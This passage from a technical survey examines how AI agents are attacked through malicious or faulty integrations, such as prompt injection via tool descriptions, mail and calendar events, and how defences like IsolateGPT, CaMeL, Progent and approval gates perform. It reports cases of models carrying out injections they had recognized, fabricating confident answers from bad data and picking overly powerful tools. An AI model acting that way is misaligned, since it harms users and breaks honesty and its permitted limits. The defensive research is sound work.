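| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 completed runs, or 22.9 percent. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shaikh and Montaruli executed the calls. In 742 runs a request reached their own server, which stood in for the attacker's, and 255 of those requests contained the secret. The other successes were mostly calls to tools on the malicious server, which recorded the calls but sent nothing further.

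The choice of framework mattered far less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none inspected descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, only because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one.

The low rates for the best models are real progress, but they apply to a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that specially written text could still get Fable 5 to run untrusted code. Recognizing an attack also does not always stop a model from following it. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but carried it out anyway.

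### Honest integrations that relay hostile text

Alice could remove the weather integration and still be at risk, because anyone who knows her address can send her a prompt injection by mail. Her mail integration would pass it to the model unchanged, as it should. The integration is neither faulty nor malicious in this case, so auditing its code or checking its author would reveal nothing wrong.

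Calendars have the same weakness. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration that combined a calendar integration, a tool for running code and a calendar event with a malicious description. The calendar integration only had to return the event, because the code tool could do the damage.

Outsiders can also try repeatedly. In a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder, attackers had 15 attempts. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5 percent of cases, against Fable 5 in 2.8 percent and against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent. VentureBeat reports higher rates for the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, however,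 all 200 attempts failed.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each message independently had a 0.4 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 200 messages would be 55 percent. This is probably too high, since a model that resists one message is likely to resist similar ones. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation predicts almost certain success by the 200th attempt, well above the measured 78.6 percent. Even so, a success rate that looks negligible for one message may matter for a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone.

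### Wrong but well-formed data

Now suppose the weather integration has a bug rather than malicious code. Its tool definition specifies temperatures in Celsius, as one of MCP's own examples does, but the weather service has started sending Fahrenheit and the integration doesn't convert it. Alice has asked her agent to mail the caretaker whenever it will freeze overnight, so that someone can protect the water pipes.

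Tonight's low will be −5 °C, which is 23 °F, and the integration returns 23. The model reads this as 23 °C, a mild night, so it sends no mail and the pipes freeze. The integration has used only its own permissions, and the model has followed Alice's instructions correctly.

The host application can check that the temperature is a number, and 23 passes. It could also reject anything outside the range from −60 to 60 °C. But a Fahrenheit value exceeds 60 only when the true temperature is above (60 − 32) / 1.8, or about 15.6 °C, so the range check would miss the bug on every frosty night, when Alice needs the check.

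Models notice plausible but wrong results less often than explicit errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault into each faulty run. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials without an introduced fault, so they detected fewer wrong values than the 58.8 percent suggests. Telling them in the prompt to check each result did not help.

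*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6 and 26 percent of runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. This typically happened when the agent accepted the faulty data on first contact.

A model may notice the problem and still give the same answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents count the catalogue records that met several conditions, while the catalogue's server misapplied the conditions without reporting an error. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0 percent of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2 percent.

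Their remedy is to check whether the server's counts add up. If 150 samples come from Norway, the Norwegian samples from women and those not from women must total 150. A server that ignores the condition about women returns 150 for both queries, for a total of 300. The host application can run these extra queries itself, without the model.

The seven open models still gave wrong answers 70.1 percent of the time after being warned that a result had failed the check. When the host application withheld the failed number, only 1.7 percent of their answers were wrong. Most of the improvement came from agents answering that they could not determine the count, so withholding the number prevents wrong answers but does not supply the right ones. *RITE* (2026) similarly found that, with a checker, agents doing online shopping tasks noticed wrong values and fetched them again more often, but completed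 only slightly more tasks.

No rule like the one for counts applies to temperatures. To catch the unit error, the host application would have to compare the forecast with that of another weather service, ideally one that gets its data from a different source.

A malicious integration can also return false data. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions Potemkin, an attack that uses tool output to mislead the agent about its environment. If the weather integration's author wanted Alice's pipes to freeze, reporting 23 degrees would be enough, and no filter for malicious instructions would flag the number.

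### Fixed formats, choices and filters

A kernel-mode driver can compare the byte count that a user-mode driver reports with the size of its own buffer, as Microsoft advises. A host application has no similar test for the free text that an integration returns. A genuine storm warning may tell people to stay at home and charge their phones, so removing every instruction from weather reports would also remove useful safety advice.

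A host application can reduce the amount of free text it accepts from an integration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an integration declare an output format and recommends that host applications check results against it. In the specification's weather example, temperature and humidity are numbers, but "conditions" can be any text, so a paragraph of malicious instructions would pass the check. Replacing that field with four choices, such as clear, cloudy, rain and snow, would block such text. If temperature were also limited to whole degrees from −60 to 60 and humidity to whole percentages from 0 to 100, the integration could return only 121 × 101 × 4 = 48,884 different answers.

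The host application also has to block the other ways an integration can pass text to the model. MCP recommends that integrations return structured data a second time as plain text, and the host application must discard this copy or the fixed format achieves little. It must also use tool descriptions from a trusted author and replace the integration's own error messages with a few standard codes. Alice then no longer gets the storm warnings, and the model doesn't see explanations that might have helped it correct a failed call. A malicious integration could still report a false frost, but the result would be an unnecessary email to the caretaker rather than a stolen mailbox.

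Filters are meant to keep free text and remove only the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that scans tool descriptions for instructions, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only recommended another tool from the same integration. The attacks it missed included some in other languages, some that read like company policy and some that arrived in tool results, which a scan of descriptions doesn't cover. Such a filter stops careless attackers, but anyone who can test an attack against it beforehand can probably get past it.

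An integration can label its tool as read-only or as returning outside content, and the host application can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. But a malicious integration can attach false labels, and Model Context Protocol notes that even accurate ones do not make the model resist prompt injection.

Developers have not agreed on who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. For user-mode drivers, by contrast, Microsoft clearly states that the kernel-mode driver receiving the data must check it.

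Fixed formats suit the weather integration because a forecast fits into three fields, but the mail integration has to pass free text to a model because Alice wants it to read what people have written to her. Any reliable protection therefore has to limit what that model can do after reading her messages, which depends on the design of the agent.

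## Separating integrations from one another inside the agent

Windows drivers that share a host process can read and overwrite each other's data, so a driver's maker may choose to run it in a separate process. Similarly, an agent usually puts the text from all its integrations into one context, even if the integrations run in separate containers. The agent needs a further internal boundary so that text from one integration cannot affect how the agent uses another's tools.

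Pirch and colleagues looked for a boundary between integrations in four popular open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found none. In all four, tools that run one after another share the model's context. In OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, a malicious skill could read another skill's private log file and write to the agent's long-term memory. These two tests did not apply to IronClaw. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which protected credentials and configuration files but did not protect skills from one another.

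Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose isolating whole tasks in a similar way. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives as little of the profile as possible and disappears when the task is done. A malicious weather report could still mislead the temporary agent, but the report's instructions would not carry over to later tasks.

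Separate contexts are easy to create, but deciding what may pass between them is harder, because an agent that passes nothing between them cannot combine its tools.

### A separate model for each integration

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built an agent in which each integration has its own instance of the model. The integration, its model and its memory run together in a separate process called a spoke. A central component, the hub, connects the spokes to the user. Suppose Alice asks this agent to mail John a report from her cloud drive:

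1. A planning model in the hub reads her request and the integrations' descriptions. It selects the mail integration for the task and the cloud drive as a helper.
2. The hub starts the mail spoke and, with Alice's permission, passes it the request and any data it needs.
3. The mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file. The spoke asks the hub for that function, and the hub replies with the required format for the request and the response.
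4. The hub compares the request with its own plan and asks Alice to approve it. If the plan did not include this step, the dialog contains a warning.
5. The cloud drive's spoke returns the file through the hub, again with Alice's approval. The mail spoke asks her once more before it sends the message.

Ordinary programs carry the messages between the hub and the spokes. They follow fixed rules, so a prompt injection cannot make them skip a check.

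Wu and colleagues assume that both the integrations and the content they process may be malicious. In one test, a user wanted to compare fares from two ride services, and one service instructed the model to add $10 to the other's fare. The attack worked when both services shared a context but failed with IsolateGPT, because the instruction reached only the malicious service's model. That service could still have reported a false fare for its own rides.

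In a larger test with 1,598 attacks, 20.2 percent succeeded against an agent without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent led to a permission dialog, each with a warning, so the remaining risk depends on whether users heed the warnings. The design does not cover attacks within a single integration, so a mail integration that turns malicious can still misuse the mail it handles.

IsolateGPT completed the benchmark tasks as well as the agent without isolation, but it took longer, especially when a task needed many integrations:

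| Integrations needed | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| 3 to 5 | 22.3 seconds | 41.6 seconds |
| 6 to 10 | 35.7 seconds | 85.1 seconds |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT slowed about three quarters of their 103 queries by less than 30 percent, but 42 of the 103 needed no integration. Running a sample of the queries cost 1.85 times as much with IsolateGPT.

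IsolateGPT does less well on harder tasks. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, compared several defences using GPT-4o. IsolateGPT reduced the average attack success rate across three collections of attacks from 23.69 to 0.12 percent. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling mail, it was among the defences that most reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks.

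IsolateGPT also relies on honest descriptions of integrations, because the hub's planning model reads them. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted these descriptions before users can install the integrations. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious description could manipulate the hub's plan. It also showed two attacks that used only a malicious integration's output. One disrupted the execution of a task, and the other hijacked the part of the hub that manages execution. The hub separates integrations from one another, but a malicious integration can attack the hub through any text its models read.

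### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the agent decide on its steps before it reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan for it in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
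3. If the plan needs information from free text, such as a date in a message, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the call's inputs and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

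A prompt injection in the text can mislead the quarantined model, but it does not reach the privileged model. The injection can change a value in the plan but cannot add a step.

CaMeL mainly addresses hostile content. Ji and colleagues tested it on the assumption that everything except tool results can be trusted, even tool descriptions, and say this matches CaMeL's own assumptions. They measured an average attack success rate of 4.81 percent against CaMeL. Most of the successes came from a benchmark in which the attacker's tools resemble tools that the user's task might need. Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that require manual configuration, so a carefully configured version might have done better.

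CaMeL's fixed plan makes many ordinary tasks harder. An agent usually looks at a result before choosing its next step, but CaMeL's privileged model cannot revise the plan in response to what a tool returns. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, but that CaMeL completed only 29.97 percent of tasks without an attack. Some attacks may fail along with the task, so a low attack success rate is less impressive in an agent that fails most of its tasks.

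The extra cost varies widely between studies:

| Test of CaMeL | Time, relative to no defence | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o, median task | Not given | 2.8 times | 2.7 times |
| *AttriGuard* (2026), Llama | 7.4 times | 3.9 times | 6.9 times |
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini | 14.4 times | 10.6 times | 28 times |
| *ToolFence* (2026), Qwen3-max | 12.9 times | Not given | Not given |

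(Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for them.) *ToolFence* attributes the delay to repeated attempts at writing the plan's code. *AgentSys* and the three papers in the table each propose a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for their tests. But Ji and colleagues, who do not propose one, also found that CaMeL and IsolateGPT reduced the ability to complete tasks the most. Someone waiting for an answer would also notice a task taking 82 seconds instead of 6.

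### Alice's forecast and mail under CaMeL

Say Alice asks her agent to mail tomorrow's forecast to the caretaker, and includes the caretaker's address in her request. The malicious weather integration returns a forecast along with an instruction to forward her latest messages to an outsider. With CaMeL, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: get the forecast for Alice's city, have the quarantined model summarize it, and mail the summary to the caretaker.
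2. The interpreter calls the weather tool and labels the result as data from the weather integration.
3. The quarantined model reads the result. The hidden instruction may lead it to write a bad summary, but it has no tool for reading or forwarding mail.
4. The interpreter checks the call to the mail tool. The recipient's address came from Alice, so the policy allows the call.
5. The mail integration sends the summary.

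Alice's messages are safe because the plan contains no step that reads them. The weather integration also cannot get them through the location field of a later request, because the plan takes the location from Alice.

The summary itself is less secure. It may contain a false temperature or a link to a fraudulent website, and the caretaker will probably trust it because it comes from Alice. The mail integration could also add a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did, because CaMeL's checks end once the interpreter approves the call and passes the message to the integration.

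The policy matters more if Alice asks the agent to send the forecast to an address mentioned in her latest mail, because the quarantined model then has to extract that address from text that an outsider may have written. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the extracted address keeps its "untrusted" label. A policy can then block mail to an untrusted address. Without such a policy, the outsider can choose where the forecast goes without changing the plan.

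The weather integration's description is another weak point. The privileged model needs to know which tools exist before it can plan to call them, so a poisoned description could lead it to include a step for reading Alice's mail. Li and colleagues designed ACE to prevent this. A model first writes an abstract plan from Alice's request alone, with steps such as "get a forecast" and "send a message". ACE then matches these steps to installed integrations, checks where the data would flow, and runs each integration in isolation. A malicious description may still influence which integration ACE chooses for the forecast, but it can't add a step to the abstract plan, which has already been written.

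ACE stopped every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark and the attacks that Li and colleagues had devised against IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues note that ACE handles only single-turn requests, because it cannot adjust its plan after seeing a result. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tries a less restrictive defense against poisoned descriptions, in which the agent plans separately for different groups of tools. This method used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo.

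### Numbers and choices in place of text

Mail is free text, so it can carry instructions that a fixed-format weather report cannot, but a quarantined model can read the mail and fill in a few fixed fields. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents this way in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model cannot control the agent's actions, and it may pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the agent's developer wrote in advance.

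Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the one in this design can respond to what it learns. For example, the calendar agent arranges a meeting by mail:

1. The quarantined model reads the other person's mail and selects the proposed times from a list of possible slots.
2. The privileged model compares these slots with the user's calendar and decides whether to accept one or suggest others.
3. If another mail is needed, a separate model writes it from the chosen slots without seeing the other person's text.

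Some free text may still be necessary, such as the meeting's location. The quarantined model can store this text in a variable, which the agent copies into the calendar without letting the privileged model read it.

Jacob and colleagues tested three such agents against versions without the protection:

| Task | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
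|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The shopping agent needed only two scores from each product review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug, the files and line numbers that looked suspicious, and the role of each section of code, but not the report's explanation of the problem. This was often enough to fix the bug, but the restriction reduced the agent's successes by about a third.

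The attacks came from reviews, mail and bug reports, not from malicious integrations. The restriction applies to text regardless of who wrote it, so it should also stop instructions in an integration's results, as long as the integration's descriptions and error messages cannot bypass it to reach the privileged model. It does not stop false data, so a dishonest review can still earn a product a high score. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave such deception out of scope.

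They describe the overhead of running at least two models as "non-negligible". Developers also have to design a suitable set of fields for each task, which took considerable testing for the bug-fixing agent. A few fields would be enough to tell Alice which messages are urgent, but not to answer a letter from a friend.

### Checking actions separately from the model

A boundary between texts may fail, so it helps to have a second one between the model's decision and its execution. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides an agent into a planner that proposes actions, a gate that checks them against fixed rules, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that reviews the records. The design assumes that an attacker has already taken control of the agent through prompt injection or that the agent itself behaves badly. It does not cover malicious code that arrives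 with an integration.

Jing tested it with 117 disguised forms of forbidden commands, such as commands that referred to a protected file by a less obvious path:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% |
| Full separation of duties with an operating system sandbox | 7.7% |

Adding the sandbox cut the rate by three quarters, to 7.7 percent. That figure comes from a model of the sandbox, but the rate was similar in a test of the real one, where 5 of 66 attacks took effect. The real sandbox also allowed the agent to delete a file on a different disk volume, a failure the model had missed. So even a well-designed division of labour inside an agent does not replace limits on the process.

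The complete system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 percent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. Matching the sandbox's rules to the gate's might therefore recover some of these tasks without weakening the gate.

Telling a model to ask for approval before dangerous actions worked much worse. In a separate sample of 59 disguised commands, Claude Opus 5 allowed 89.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra allowed all of them, assuming that an agent approves its own requests.

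Jing also found that the gate has to approve the exact bytes that will run. In an earlier version, an attacker could get a harmless script approved and then replace it before the executor ran it. Checking the file again just before execution raised the block rate for file changes and misused approvals from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

### What isolation costs in completed tasks

People connect several integrations to an agent so they can combine them. For example, an agent might read a setting from a file and use it to query a database. A boundary that blocks all data transfers between integrations would also block this task. If isolation makes agents much less useful, users will turn it off.

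In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured this trade-off for MCP servers. They used 847 attack scenarios and five servers: one each for files, the version-control program Git, databases and Slack messages, and one they built to test unusual uses of the protocol. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The attacker could control one server or plant text in the data a server retrieved.

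Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded in 61.3 percent of cases with MCP, compared with 19.7 percent when the same tools were connected to the model directly. Across all types of attack, the rates were 52.8 and 26.4 percent. The risk also grew with the number of connected servers, one of which was always malicious:

| Result | One server | Two servers | Three servers | Five servers |
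|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that also affected another server's operations | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

An instruction telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success of attacks between servers only from 61.3 to 47.2 percent. Enforced boundaries did better:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
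|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user for approval lowers the attack success rate by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8, which is about 4.4 points less attack success for each point of lost completion. Going from approval to a complete block lowers them by a further 23.0 and 25.6 points, or about 0.9 points less attack success for each point of lost completion. Approval is therefore a much better tradeoff if users make good decisions. Maloyan and Namiot assume that users read every request carefully, but they warn that people who see many requests may start approving them out of habit.

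They also propose an extension to MCP called AttestMCP. Servers use signed certificates to prove which functions they may offer, each message carries proof of which server sent it, and data passes between servers only with the user's approval. This reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 percent and added about 8 milliseconds to a message, or about 2 once the certificate had been checked. But the results for attacks between servers are inconsistent. The paper reports a success rate of 8.7 percent for these attacks under AttestMCP, the same as for a complete block. AttestMCP asks the user by default, however, and asking the user had a rate of 31.7 percent in the comparison above, so its protection against these attacks under the default setting is uncertain.

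The attack rates are also out of date, because all three models are from 2024. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests in July 2026, the best models followed fewer than 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks. The loss of completed tasks will probably last longer, because even a very capable model cannot use data that a boundary withholds. As models get better at resisting prompt injection, a complete block will prevent fewer successful attacks but still interfere with the same tasks. It remains worthwhile where an attacker can try many times or where one success would do serious harm.

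How disruptive a boundary is also depends on what has to cross it. Jacob and colleagues' meeting agent lost no performance because it needed only a list of time slots, whereas their bug-fixing agent lost 23 percentage points. Alice's weather and mail integrations rarely need to exchange more than a temperature, so she would hardly notice a strict boundary between them. If she attaches documents to mail all day, an equally strict boundary between her documents and her mail would interrupt her with every attachment.

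## Deciding in advance what an integration may do

Premise 4 is that someone can state an integration's permissions in advance and keep them small. Drivers satisfy this premise well, because each serves one kind of device and its maker puts a few settings in the installation file. Christodorescu and colleagues object that an agent's needs change with each request, and that there is no fixed program an expert could inspect to determine those needs.

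Permissions are harder to decide in advance when the user makes a second request. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, then asks it to summarize the same issue. The agent still needs permission to read the issue but no longer needs permission to write to it. It could clear its context and work out its permissions again, which is safe but loses everything it has learned so far. If it keeps the context, text that an outsider posted on the issue may influence which permissions it gets next.

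The objection is weaker for a single integration. A calendar integration, for instance, never needs to transfer money. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a list covering every request allows more than any one request needs. Google Calendar offers outside programs 37 functions, and looking up one appointment takes only one or two. During the lookup, a malicious integration could misuse the rest.

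### Four ways to set permissions

| Method | Time of the decision | Who can err, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list from the developer | Before installation | The developer requests more than the tools need, by mistake or on purpose |
| Administrator's policy | Before anyone uses the agent | The administrator misjudges what a job requires or overlooks a route to the data |
| Approval of each call | During the task | The user approves without reading, or misunderstands the call |
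| Policy derived from the request | At the start of each task, with later updates | A model misreads the request, or the user words it vaguely |

Even large companies request permissions that their connectors don't need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions of nine connectors in ChatGPT and Claude with the minimum their tools required, and six had more. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector offered only tools for reading, but its permissions also let it change and delete events. Those permissions covered 12 functions when 5 would have been enough.

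### A limit set by an administrator

A company can set its own limits, whatever the developer requests. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and a company's data. The person responsible for a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do with it. Whoever sets up a particular agent can add restrictions but not remove them.

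The checkpoint applies both policies before a call reaches the data source. It can block the call, restrict a search to one project, or hold the call until a person approves or rejects it. It also removes forbidden records and fields from the data source's answer before passing it to the model.

The researchers, who work at the data company Redpanda Data, tested this with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6 percent when the model had only written instructions and 0.2 percent when the checkpoint was added.

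The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points, so many of the lost successes had probably depended on data the agent should not have seen. Four answers still leaked an exact protected value, which the agent had reconstructed without receiving it.

The checkpoint enforces a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one, so the administrator still has to choose the right limit. The checkpoint can remove a field only if it has a description of where that field is in the answer. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared an output format. For the others, somebody has to write the description and keep it up to date. That may be worthwhile for a company's customer database, but Alice has no administrator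 to do it for her at home.

### What users approve

Asking the user to approve each call removes the need to predict what the integration will do, because the user sees the actual action. This works only if the user reads each request and recognizes harmful ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern routine commands. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

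In a more direct test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

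An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in a favorable result, but the gap is very large.

People outside the software industry did better with plainly worded requests, though not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of these.

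Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. This group let 60 percent of the unrequested actions through. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan could not determine why they approved more than the first group. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because all the later recruits joined the group with standing rules.

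The choice of "ask" itself counts against premise 4. Every private-data action in the study was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with any request, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Those who chose "ask" didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so they put off the decision.

Approval also covers only the call that the user sees, so even a careful user could not have caught postmark-mcp's hidden recipient this way.

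### How Progent checks a call

The fourth method derives the permissions from the request. Developers cannot rely on the model doing the task to limit itself. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current step of its plan. An agent using a calculator, for instance, should not be able to send email.

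*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also limits the inputs a tool may receive. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the call's inputs. A condition can require an input to equal an exact value, fall within a range, come from a list or match a text pattern.

Progent checks every call after the model generates it and before the tool runs. It looks up the rules for that tool and applies those that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. When a rule blocks a call, it also determines whether Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the model can try something else. An ordinary program does the checking, without a model.

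Suppose Alice asks her agent on Monday, December 7, to arrange a half-hour meeting with Bob on Thursday afternoon. In Progent's notation, a suitable rule for her calendar integration might be:

```
allow create_event when {
  date == "2026-12-10",
  13 <= start and start <= 16.5,
  minutes == 30,
  attendees.length == 1 and attendees[0] == "bob@example.com"
}, fallback return "Only a half-hour with Bob on Thursday afternoon."
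```

Three calls show how it works:

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a half-hour event with Bob on Thursday at 14:00 | Allowed | Every condition holds |
| Create the same event with an outsider as a second attendee | Blocked | The list of attendees is too long |
| Create a half-hour event with Bob on Friday at 10:00 | Blocked | The date and the hour do not match |

The second call is harmful because the outsider would receive the invitation and anything written in it. Text from the weather integration might have led the model to add that person, but the rule blocks the call even if nothing identifies the text as an attack. The policy would also block a call to delete Alice's other appointments, because it has no rule for that tool.

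The Friday call is ambiguous. If Bob is busy all Thursday, Alice may be glad to meet him on Friday, or she may be travelling that day. She didn't specify whether Friday would work, so no rule derived from her request can settle the question.

The rule also places no condition on the event's description, so a prompt injection could get the model to copy Alice's private notes into the invitation to Bob. And a malicious calendar integration could add the outsider after Progent has approved the call.

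### How Progent writes and changes its rules

Alice wouldn't write such a rule herself. Progent has a language model write the first policy from her request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. After each tool call, the policy can change in three steps:

1. A model decides whether the call could have produced information that matters for the policy. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
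2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one.

If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. The solver checks this by searching for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

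If the calendar shows that Bob is free on Thursday only at 15:00, a new rule with that exact time is narrower, so Progent adopts it. If Bob is free only on Friday, a rule that replaces Thursday with Friday allows different calls, though no more of them than before, so Progent treats the change as an expansion.

The developer or user chooses whether Progent refuses all expansions, accepts them all, applies separate rules for each tool or asks a person. If it refuses them all, Alice gets no meeting, but if it accepts them all, a malicious calendar integration can report that Thursday is full and move the meeting to Friday.

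### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so a person would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve each call. The third row matters most because it covers a user who approves everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment nearly did. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has read anything hostile.

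On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools for the task, which a malicious integration can easily supply. Like CaMeL's planning model, the model that writes Progent's first policy reads the tool descriptions, so a malicious integration could try to influence the rules through them.

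*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for relying on handwritten rules, which are prone to error, and warns that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver helps prevent this loosening only if someone rejects the bad expansions.

MiniScope has a program choose permissions instead of the model. The agent submits its planned calls, and the program uses the service's published documentation to calculate the smallest set of account scopes that covers them. It then asks the user for any missing scopes. This added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose the scopes instead, the commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases and the open models in 20 to 34 percent.

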